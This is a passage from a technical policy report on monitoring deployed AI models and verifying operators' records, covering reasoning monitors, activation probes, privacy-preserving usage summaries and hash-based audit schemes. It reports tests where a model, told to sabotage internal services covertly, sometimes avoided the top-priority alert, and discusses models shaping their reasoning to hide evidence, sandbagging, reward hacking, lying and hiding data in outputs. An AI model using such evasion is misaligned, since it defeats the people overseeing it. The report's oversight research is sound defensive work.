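An operator can also let the monitor read the model's reasoning and tool calls. Tool calls show what an agent did, which may differ from what it reported to the customer. Reasoning can show why the agent acted, and it often comes before the action. Alfano and colleagues group a harmful tool call with the reasoning that leads to it, so an alert during the reasoning counts as a correct detection. If the system reacts quickly enough, such an alert can stop the call before it runs.

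OpenAI measured the value of each kind of text by giving monitors different views of Astra's work. One monitor saw the reasoning, another the outputs and tool calls, and another everything. The monitors judged, for example, whether Astra had cheated on a coding task or whether a hint had influenced its answer. OpenAI's score rises with both a monitor's recall and the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. If the score is the product of the two, a monitor that achieves 90% on each scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores zero.

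Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than the monitor that saw only outputs and tool calls. A monitor that cannot read the reasoning can miss deliberate underperformance, for example, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model could not solve the problem or underperformed deliberately, and only the reasoning might reveal which.

This advantage may not last. Astra's reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost absent. Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI told several models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep evidence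 out of it.

OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to sabotage copies of the company's internal services and hide what it was doing. Monitors with access to Astra's actions detected far more sabotage than the monitor with access only to its reasoning. Astra almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that had the full record, but it sometimes avoided the top-priority alert in OpenAI's production system, which pages the security team.

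A monitor should therefore have both kinds of text. OpenAI now monitors most of its customers' use of Astra with tools, and gives the monitor the full record. The monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. The tests above concern a model that misbehaves on its own, so they are weaker evidence about misuse by customers, where the model may be following a request that looks legitimate and have no bad intention to reveal.

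An outside monitor would find reasoning text harder to get than outputs, because often only the operator has all of it. Operators also guard it to prevent distillation, and OpenAI considers it particularly important to protect exact reasoning on cybersecurity.

### Summaries that hide individuals

Sometimes a company or regulator only wants to know how people use a model. Clio, a system Anthropic introduced in December 2024, lets analysts see this without reading any conversations. A model first briefly describes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and summary. The system then removes groups that are too small and checks the remaining summaries for private information. An analyst might learn what share of conversations concerned debugging websites, but not who had them.

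Clio also found misuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. It grouped similar prompts from a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To remove them, Anthropic had to trace the group of prompts back to the accounts, a step that anonymous summaries are meant to prevent.

Anthropic has since used the same method to report on how people use Claude at work. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a system called Urania that offers a stronger privacy guarantee. It adds random noise to the grouping and counting, so including or removing any one conversation can change the published result only slightly. Clio depends on models to recognise and remove private details, and they can make mistakes.

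A regulator could use such summaries to see whether requests about pathogens were increasing, or to decide which subjects need a rule, but not to enforce a rule against specified harms. If the system publishes only groups of at least 100 conversations, the 30 that someone needs to plan an attack will either be left out or be absorbed into a larger group called "microbiology questions". Adding noise makes them even harder to find, because it is designed to obscure any one conversation. Summaries also arrive after the conversations have ended, too late to block an answer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the system for zero-retention customers, is more useful for enforcement because its reports concern a particular customer.

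### Machine reading and human reading

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests directly affects users' privacy, unlike monitoring a training run. A system that reads every conversation to find a few dangerous ones treats every user as a suspect. People who know about the monitoring may avoid sensitive questions even when the answers would help them.

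Defenders of text monitoring reply that a program can read the text without any person reading it. The model has to process the text anyway to answer. If a second program on the same machines scores the text and keeps nothing, no person learns anything new about the customer. At the 0.05% flag rate, 999,500 of every million exchanges would not be escalated. Encrypted inference could hide the text from the operator's own software, but then an ordinary text monitor could not read it either.

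The reply is strong for exchanges that the monitor passes and weaker for the 500 it flags. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a certain risk level to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers. Because real breaches are so rare, most of the people behind the 500 alerts may be innocent, and they are likely to be people with unusual but legitimate interests, such as toxicologists and security researchers. Session history makes a monitor more accurate, but it also lets a reviewer read much more about each of them.

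Privacy also depends on who chooses what the program looks for. Anthropic's method lets the company cover a new danger by editing the constitution and retraining the classifiers. A government with authority over the list of subjects could add political organising as easily as nerve agents, and customers would not notice until the service began refusing their requests or reporting them. Limiting human access is therefore not enough to protect privacy. The law would also have to restrict which subjects the monitor may search for and let someone outside the operator see changes to the list.

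## Reading activations

A text monitor has to read a conversation that the model serving the customer has already processed. That model's activations contain much of the information a monitor would need about the text, and a probe scores them directly. The probe adds very little computation, but it has to run inside the operator's serving software.

### How a probe works

The activations for one token at one layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Beam, the model that Reflection AI built its probe for, each vector has 5,120 numbers. A single number usually has no obvious meaning, but the vectors for harmful and harmless text differ enough that a simple formula can often tell them apart.

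The simplest version is a linear probe. It takes the vector x at one chosen layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant b. It then converts the total, z, to a score between 0 and 1:

z = w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + ... + w(d)x(d) + b

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose a vector had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, with a constant of −1. Then z = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and the score is about 0.67. A monitor would flag this token if its alert threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9.

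To find the probe's weights, developers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations, and adjust the probe until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low. The model itself doesn't change. Developers usually choose which layer to read by trial and error.

A linear probe on one of Beam's layers needs about 10,000 operations per token. This is negligible next to the 46 billion or so operations that Beam itself needs per token, using 23 billion of its 501 billion weights. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being monitored.

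### Why probes need memory

A probe produces a score for every token, and the monitor has to turn thousands of scores into one decision. Simple methods of combining them fail on long text. Suppose a conversation of 100,000 tokens contains 50 harmful ones with z = 6, and z is −2 for all the others. The average is −1.996, so a probe that averages the scores will miss the harmful part. Taking the highest score instead will catch it, but will also raise a false alarm on a harmless conversation if even one of its 100,000 tokens scores high.

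Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both failures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, some about cyberattacks and some harmless, then tested the probes on requests surrounded by large amounts of code. The harmless requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged |
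|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted toward tokens the probe has learned to favour | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest weighted average of any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last method works best overall because one odd token cannot easily set off an alarm and a long harmless text cannot dilute a short harmful passage. Training the weighted average on long requests reduced the share of attacks it missed to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

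A ten-token window leaves out everything before it. A command that overwrites a database may be routine maintenance or sabotage, and the evidence may have come thousands of tokens earlier. The model's own activations carry some of that context forward, since the model compares each token with the ones before it. Alfano and colleagues also gave their probe a memory of 128 numbers. At each token, the probe updates every number in the memory:

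new value = (1 − g) × old value + g × candidate

The probe computes the candidate and g, a number between 0 and 1, from the current activation. It keeps the old value when g is near 0 and replaces it with the candidate when g is near 1. During training, the probe learns which tokens are worth storing. Because the memory has a fixed size, the computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

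With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe with memory caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the best version without memory caught 83.3%. The probe with memory also flagged slightly more harmless passages, 10.8% against 8.7%, but it still did better when the researchers compared the two at equal false positive rates. The two did about equally well when trained on 10,000 labelled passages, and the advantage of memory grew as the number rose toward a million.

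### Reflection AI's probe

The probe with memory outperformed the text monitors in the cyber misuse test described above. It compresses the 5,120 numbers at layer 26 to 64, updates its memory and produces a score. It has about 350,000 weights and needs about 690,000 operations per token. Kimi K3, the best of the text monitors at the 5% setting, uses 104 billion weights for each token it reads, which takes about 300,000 times as many operations.

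The researchers tested the monitors on long records of agents' work, which they divided into passages, each a single request, action or explanation. They used a separate group of records to set two thresholds for each monitor, a loose one that flagged at most 5% of the harmless records and a strict one that flagged at most 1%. The last row of the table comes from a different test, on real coding sessions.

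| Share flagged | Probe, loose | Kimi K3, loose | Probe, strict | Kimi K3, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless passages | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Records containing harm | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless records | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.00% |

At the loose setting, the probe is much better than the other monitor at finding where in a record the harm occurs, but the two are almost equal at detecting whether a record contains any harm. An operator that wants to stop a particular tool call needs to locate the harm, while detecting harmful records is enough for deciding which accounts to review. The best training labels also depend on the purpose. Probes trained on labels for each passage were much better at locating harm, and probes trained on one label per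 record were slightly better at identifying harmful records.

At the strict setting, which is closer to what a large service could tolerate, the probe misses about a third of harmful passages. False alarms are fairly rare in ordinary coding sessions. A service with 100,000 such sessions a day would get about 560 at the loose setting and 90 at the strict one. Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms, but it judged each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

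Text monitors also did better on short, isolated requests at low false positive rates. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the probe at its strict setting caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. At those rates, a million harmless requests a day on similar subjects would produce 20,000 daily false alarms from the probe and 1,300 from Kimi K3.

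Reflection AI tested its own probe on its own model, and the training and test labels came from the same procedure, in which language models answered a series of questions about each passage. The probe could learn from a million examples how that procedure tends to label passages, while Kimi K3 had only the written policy. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from specialised training rather than from any extra information in the activations.

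For live monitoring, the alert also has to come early enough. Of the 2,828 records that contained harm, the probe first raised an alert before or during the first harmful passage in 1,865, after it in 795, and never in 168. An operator using the probe to block the first harmful step would succeed at best about two-thirds of the time.

A late alert can still prevent later steps. The probe did better on recorded attacks. Of 15,507 attempts to get past Beam's safeguards, 1,282 had succeeded, and the probe flagged all but 87 of those by the end of the model's response. This would have cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well it would work against attackers who could adapt to it.

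To measure the effect on speed, Alfano and colleagues served Beam on four chips and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With the probe on a fifth chip and 64 users at once, the system generated 0.6% fewer tokens a second. But the fifth chip added a quarter more hardware, so output per chip fell by about 20%. When the probe shared one of the four chips instead, output fell by only 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing therefore gives more output per chip, unless one extra chip can do the scoring for several groups of four.

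### Combining probes with text monitors

Google's researchers compared their monitors on a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64%. A text monitor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, had an error of 3.71% and cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower errors than the probe, at 2.04% and 2.21%.

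The researchers also combined the two monitors by giving the probe two thresholds. The system passes a request that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends anything in between to a language model, whose decision is final. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the ranges of uncertainty were wide. The probes in these tests read only requests, not the monitored model's answers. According to Kramár and colleagues, the findings informed Google's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini.

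Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the two monitors differently. A linear probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a text classifier. The system then averages the two results, giving the probe slightly more weight:

final z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If z is 2 for the probe and −3 for the classifier, the final value is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which gives a score of 0.44. This is below a threshold of 0.5, though the probe's score alone would have been above it.

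Averaging helps most when two monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on a set of attacks, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. The probe paired with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers, which is another reason to run a second check before refusing an answer.

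This system needed about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier described earlier. If that classifier added about 36% to the computation for inference, the newer system adds less than 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of paid attacks, participants found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, or about five per million, compared with 8.8 per million for the two-stage system without a probe. One success is too few to show that the system is more resistant, but it suggests that reducing the computation did not make the protection much weaker.

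Attackers can evade probes. Google's selected probe missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them.

In both companies' designs, activation access reduces but does not remove the need for text access. At Anthropic's rate, a text classifier would still read 55,000 of every million exchanges. It would not have to read the rest, which saves money, but privacy improves less because the probe still scores every conversation.

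### How much an auditor gains from seeing inside

The studies above compare monitors that the operator runs for itself. A regulator deciding whether to demand activations needs to know how much more an outsider could learn with them than from outputs alone, and whether the outsider could learn the same thing in another way. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources together: how far into the model an auditor could see, how much data it had, and how much computing power it had, which they represented by the size of the probe it could train.

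The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next level added the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels added hidden layers, from the one nearest the output back toward the input. For every combination of the three resources, the researchers trained probes 64 times with different random choices. They drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects a combination with high access and little data to one with low access and plenty of data, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

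In the fairness task, the auditor had to estimate how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and gave the auditor between four and 100 queries for each estimate. When the auditor's probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs has little reason to look inside the model.

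Whether an auditor could detect manipulated evidence depended on what it could access. In tests on 1,500 small models that gave yes-or-no answers, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. This input was as close as possible to the original query but produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. An auditor that saw only the answer had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had.

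Access to the score behind the answer raised the auditor's AUC by 0.08 on average, and adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. Adding the middle layer made almost no difference. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it still held details of the input that later layers had lost. More queries also helped once the auditor could read activations, but only up to about 100 per model.

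The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. The researchers used four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a reply counted as a lie only if the model could otherwise answer correctly. The input to the auditor's probe did not include that instruction.

For detecting lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More examples could replace some of this access. With 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, the AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 examples and one hidden layer. With 3,000 examples and one layer, it was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The need for access also varied by model. The reply text alone gave an AUC of 0.91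 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

The manipulation result matters most to a verifier who suspects the operator. If the operator can choose which output to show, seeing more outputs may not expose the deception. A language model's answer contains much more information than a yes or no, so it might reveal more than the outputs in this experiment did. The simulated developer handed over the real activations for the substitute input, but an operator that controls the serving software could invent them, so the verifier would need a way to check them.

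The result for lies suggests that a monitor may need activations from only one layer, or an eightieth of the activations in an 80-layer model. But the number of layers needed depends on the task. Cunningham and colleagues' misuse probe performed worse when they trained it on fewer layers. A rule that set the same depth of access for all kinds of monitoring would give some monitors too little and others more than they need.

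None of the three tasks shows how well a probe would find misuse in live traffic. The simulated audits examined a model or a prepared set of responses, whereas a live monitor has to find a few breaches among millions of innocent requests from unselected users. Goyal and colleagues reported AUC for two of the tasks rather than recall at a low false positive rate, and they did not measure delay or the effect on customers.

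In their test, probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies, which is a concern for live monitoring. Probes with full access and the most data averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one kind, two models' probes were no better than chance. More training data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. An operator would not notice such a failure until someone collected labelled examples of the new behaviour.

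Operators still have reason to use probes to detect a model's own misbehaviour, especially when the model writes too little reasoning for a text monitor to judge. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model games a test instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect this behaviour in real time. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

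### The price of activation access

The operator has to change its serving software to capture activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how the company made its own version of an inference server to capture activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. Goodfire tried to keep its changes small because such software is highly optimised.

An operator can make changes like these for its own monitoring, but it will be more reluctant to let a regulator make them, because the regulator's code would run on every token. If customers receive text only after the probe has scored it, a fault in the probe could hold up every answer. The operator could instead write the code itself and send the regulator only the scores, but then the regulator would need proof that the operator had run the right probe on the right activations.

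A probe also works for only one model, because its weights refer to particular positions in that model's vectors and a new model arranges its information differently. To train a new probe, the developer can run the same labelled conversations through the new model, even if another model wrote them. Alfano and colleagues trained on 2.1 billion tokens. Running that many tokens through Beam once, at 46 billion operations per token, takes about 10^20 operations, or 90 hours on a single chip at the speeds assumed earlier. That is a small amount of computation for a large operator, but someone also has to test the new probe before the new model goes into service.

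The training data also has to resemble the service's real traffic. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of their probe on synthetic records and another on a mixture of synthetic and other records. They tested both on records from outside the synthetic set, most of which came from actual use. The first version scored 0.70 and the second 0.84 on an AUC restricted to false positive rates below 10%. An outside body building its own probe would therefore need samples of customers' conversations, even if the finished probe reported only a score.

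The other difficulty is explaining an alert to the person accused. A text monitor can quote a sentence and give a reason, although that reason may not be what produced its score. A probe can show the token at which the score passed the threshold, but a court could not read a rule from its 350,000 numbers and apply it. The operator can use the alert as grounds for examining the conversation and base any penalty on the text, but only if it keeps the text.

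Researchers are trying to turn activations into words. *Activation Oracles* describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, such a model recovers a secret word that the other model had been trained to hide. The answers might help an investigator decide where to look, but a court would have to ask whether the interpreting model had read the activations correctly. The demonstration also suggests that activations can reveal content that never appeared in the output, so an operator that stores them should protect them at least as carefully as text, in addition to bearing the high cost of storage.

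Many large models, including Beam, divide part of a layer into smaller networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The operator could record which experts handled each token without storing the activation vectors, though this approach is untried. Suppose the 80-layer model in the earlier example had 256 experts in each layer and sent each token through eight of them. One byte is enough to identify an expert, so the log would take up 80 × 8 = 640 bytes per token, about 2,000 times less than the 1.3 megabytes for the full activations.

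A verifier might compare such a log with one from a re-run of the same request, much as it might use activation fingerprints to check a model's identity. A monitor might also look for patterns of experts typical of a forbidden subject. But the choice of experts depends on the text, so the log could reveal something about what a customer wrote. Researchers would have to measure how much it reveals before a regulator could treat it as less intrusive than reading the conversation.

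## Checking that the evidence is true: commitments, replay, enclaves and proofs

An operator that wants to break a rule can falsify its usage records, feed invented activations to a probe, or leave forbidden requests out of the log. Even a monitor with perfect recall would then find nothing, because the records would show only permitted work. A verifier that suspects the operator therefore has to make sure that the records are complete, that nobody altered them later, and that they describe what the chips did.

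### Commit first, challenge later

A commitment prevents the operator from altering a record later. The operator, or a device on its network, runs the record through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. The verifier receives only the fingerprint and can't recover the data from it. If the verifier later asks for the record, the operator must produce data with the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data that matches.

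A commitment doesn't make a record true, since an operator can commit to a lie. It can also commit to only some of its records. *Commit-and-challenge* deals with both problems by hashing the traffic itself and re-running part of the work:

1. A device at the edge of the data centre hashes everything that enters or leaves, and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the data behind the hashes.
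3. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator produces the matching requests and outputs, and states which model, settings and seed it used.
5. A separate set of chips re-runs the requests, and the verifier learns whether the results match the hashes.

The verifier must choose which requests to check after the operator has committed to its records. An operator that knew the choice in advance could handle those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. The verifier must also treat a missing record as a false one, or the operator could discard whatever it didn't want to explain.

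### The gateway device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June 2026, describes a detailed design for the hashing device. The device sits just behind the gateway that decrypts customers' traffic, so it hashes readable text. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator stores the keys with its records.

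With such a device, the verifier fears that the operator will tamper with the hashes, and the operator fears that the device will send out more than hashes. Rival states would find it hard to agree on a chip that both trust, so the design uses optical splitters. These passive components divide the light in a fibre and give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can compute the hashes itself and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else. The verifier can check the operator's parts of the device in the same way.

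The device also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic, such as the timing of packets or the numbers in their headers. It releases packets on a fixed schedule and puts random values in the header fields that can be changed freely. The operator and the verifier each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the values alone. If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the combination has a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random.

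| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The hashes, when each arrived, and whether challenged records matched | The text or the model's weights |
| Operator | A copy of every hash, and which records the verifier has challenged | Which records the verifier will challenge next |

How well a hash hides the text from the verifier depends on how much data it covers. If a hash covered a single output token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same way and find the one that matches. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing 100 packets at a time.

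Larger units also mean fewer hashes to store, but each challenge then requires re-running more work. One hash for a month of traffic would take almost no space, but checking it would require repeating the month's work.

The paper estimates the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, the verifier would keep 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Nearly all of the operator's data would be formatting, because a chatbot service may wrap each token in about 200 bytes of it. If the operator stored two bytes per token and rebuilt the formatting when challenged, it would need only 12.6 petabytes, and the drives would cost about €225,000.

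Privacy may be a bigger problem than the cost of the drives. The operator has to keep every customer's text for as long as the verifier may challenge it, which conflicts with zero-retention agreements and with a 30-day limit on storage.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device. The researchers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months from parts already on sale, since stock exchanges use similar hardware to timestamp trades. The device works only if all traffic passes through it, so inspectors would have to check that the building has no other connection. Even then, the operator could run a secret job inside and keep the results there. The device makes it hard to get a large result out, such as a new model, but a very short one is much harder to stop. A verifier concerned about short results also has to account for how the chips spent their time.

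### How many records to check

The verifier can't re-run everything, so it needs to know how large a sample is enough. Suppose a share p of the records is false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p, and k independent picks are all true with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. In the gateway paper's example, 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges. The chance that it misses every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so it has a 96% chance of catching the operator. On a service with 500 million requests a day, 3,200 challenges cover fewer than one request in 150,000.

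For a 95% chance of detection, the number of challenges is roughly three divided by p:

| Share of records that are false | Challenges for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

An operator that wants to evade a cap or a reporting duty has to hide a lot of work. If it misdescribes 1% of 500 million daily requests, it creates 5 million false records a day, and a verifier will probably find at least one with 300 challenges. The verifier can also spread its challenges over time. With 100 a day for 30 days, it has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records throughout that period.

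Sampling is a poor way to enforce rules about rare events, such as a rule against specified harms, where a serious breach may involve only a few requests. If the operator hid one attacker's 30 requests among a day's 500 million, the verifier would need to challenge about 50 million requests, a tenth of the day's traffic, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Sampling is better suited to rules about totals and routine practice.

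Sampling can still help to enforce a procedural rule like the one described earlier, which requires the operator to run a monitor on every request. The operator commits to the monitor's score for each request, and the verifier checks a sample of the scores. The verifier will probably catch an operator that switches off the monitor for 0.1% of its traffic, but probably not one that switches it off for a single favoured customer whose 500 requests a day make up one in a million of the total.

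The formula also assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs twice as many challenges. False alarms are at least as serious a problem. A test that wrongly rejects 0.1% of honest records would produce about three false accusations if an honest operator were challenged 3,200 times. Re-running therefore has to be very accurate, and ordinary inference software makes that difficult.

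### Why a re-run may give a different answer

Chips round the result of each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such additions for each token. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip handles together (the *batch size*).

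One token changed by rounding can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software with the model always choosing its top-scoring token, produced 80 different answers. A verifier that required identical text would therefore often wrongly flag honest operators.

The verifier can avoid part of the problem by giving the model the original prompt and the recorded answer, then checking which token the model would have chosen at each position. Each choice is based on the recorded tokens before it, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect later ones. This is also faster than generating the answer, because the chips can process all the recorded tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

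### Token-DiFR: measuring how far a token is from the expected one

Even at a single position, the verifier needs to decide whether a different token results from rounding or is a sign of cheating. Token-DiFR, the main method Karvonen and colleagues propose, uses the seed to do this.

Much inference software picks a token by multiplying random noise by the temperature, adding it to each candidate's score, and taking the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the procedure described at the start. Because the seed determines the noise, the verifier can reproduce it exactly. Suppose three candidates have scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, the temperature is 1, and the noise is 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0. The totals are 3.2, 3.3 and 1.5, so the verifier expects the second token. If the operator's record contains the first, the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it contains the third,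 the gap is 1.8, which is much more suspicious. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with results from machines it knows are run honestly.

In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was fixed. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 output tokens. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, in this case four instead of the usual 16. It saves memory and may make answers worse, so a company could profit by serving the compressed model while charging for the full one. An operator that does this usually does it to every request, so a few random checks are enough.

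Subtler changes take more text to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the verifier needed up to a few thousand tokens to detect every fault tested, including a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. With a model of 30 billion weights, the temperature change was hard to detect when the verifier had to accept output from either of two types of chip as valid, because the rounding differences between the chips were similar in size to the change. A regulator that wants accurate checks therefore has a reason to limit which hardware an operator may use, or at least to require the operator to record which chip handled each request.

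Token-DiFR adds no overhead while the operator serves customers, apart from storing the seeds. But the operator must not be free to pick a seed after seeing the output, since it could then search for one that makes a false output look genuine. A rule could, for example, require the operator to derive each seed from the request's serial number.

A mismatch isn't proof of fraud. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. In tests of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, some matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how they called tools. An operator could use the same test to find its own faults, which gives it a reason to install the software before any law requires it.

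### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the activations

The operator can also record a small part of the model's internal state. TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, saves the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer, in compressed form. The verifier runs the recorded text through the declared model and checks whether the same activations are largest and have nearly the same values. Fingerprints of this kind take 5 to 20 bytes per token, compared with 1.3 megabytes for all the activations of the 80-layer model in the earlier example.

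Activations contain much more information than a single output token, so a fingerprint of them can reveal a substituted model from very little text. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold failed to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations with a random projection and detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from only two output tokens. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but the weakness they found is in TOPLOC's threshold, not in fingerprinting itself.

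All such fingerprints have a more basic limit, which is that they can't show that the declared model wrote the text, only that it has these activations when given the text. An operator could take an answer from a forbidden model, run it through the approved one, and save the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would match perfectly. Token-DiFR makes this substitution harder to hide, because the approved model, with the same seed, would have chosen many different tokens. A verifier concerned about the source of an output should therefore test the tokens and use activation fingerprints as a quick additional check on the model.

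### Bit-exact replay

Any test that allows for rounding lets a dishonest operator choose among the tokens the test would accept, and so hide information in ordinary-looking answers. The gateway paper estimates that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way under a strict test. At that rate, an operator with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every output, but it explains why researchers want to remove the tolerance.

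Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that much of the apparent randomness isn't random. Two runs on the same type of chip gave identical results, down to the last bit, when five things were the same:

- the type of chip
- the versions of all the software
- the number format of the weights and the routine that handles it
- the way the software divided the model among chips
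- the batch size

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but the operator can record it as one extra number each time the chips run the model. Cankaya found true randomness only in certain routines for compressed weights, where the order of addition depended on which part of the chip finished first. An operator would have to avoid those routines.

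The verifier needs to know how many other requests were in the batch but not their content, which never affected the result in Cankaya's experiments. Other customers' requests can therefore stay private. But the content may matter in some cases. Karvonen and colleagues note that in mixture-of-experts models, the choice of expert for one token can depend on what else is in the batch.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It correctly predicted results from four types of Nvidia chip, so a verifier may not need to own the same hardware as the operator. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights, and one covered a complete pass through the model. An ordinary processor is far slower than an AI chip, so this approach looks more suitable for settling a disputed record than for thousands of routine challenges.

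With exact replay, the comparison either passes or fails, and rounding errors become useful evidence. If an operator hides extra work by adding requests to a batch, the change in batch size may alter the last digits of the declared results. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and with prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, batch size often had no effect on the results while the model was reading the prompt.

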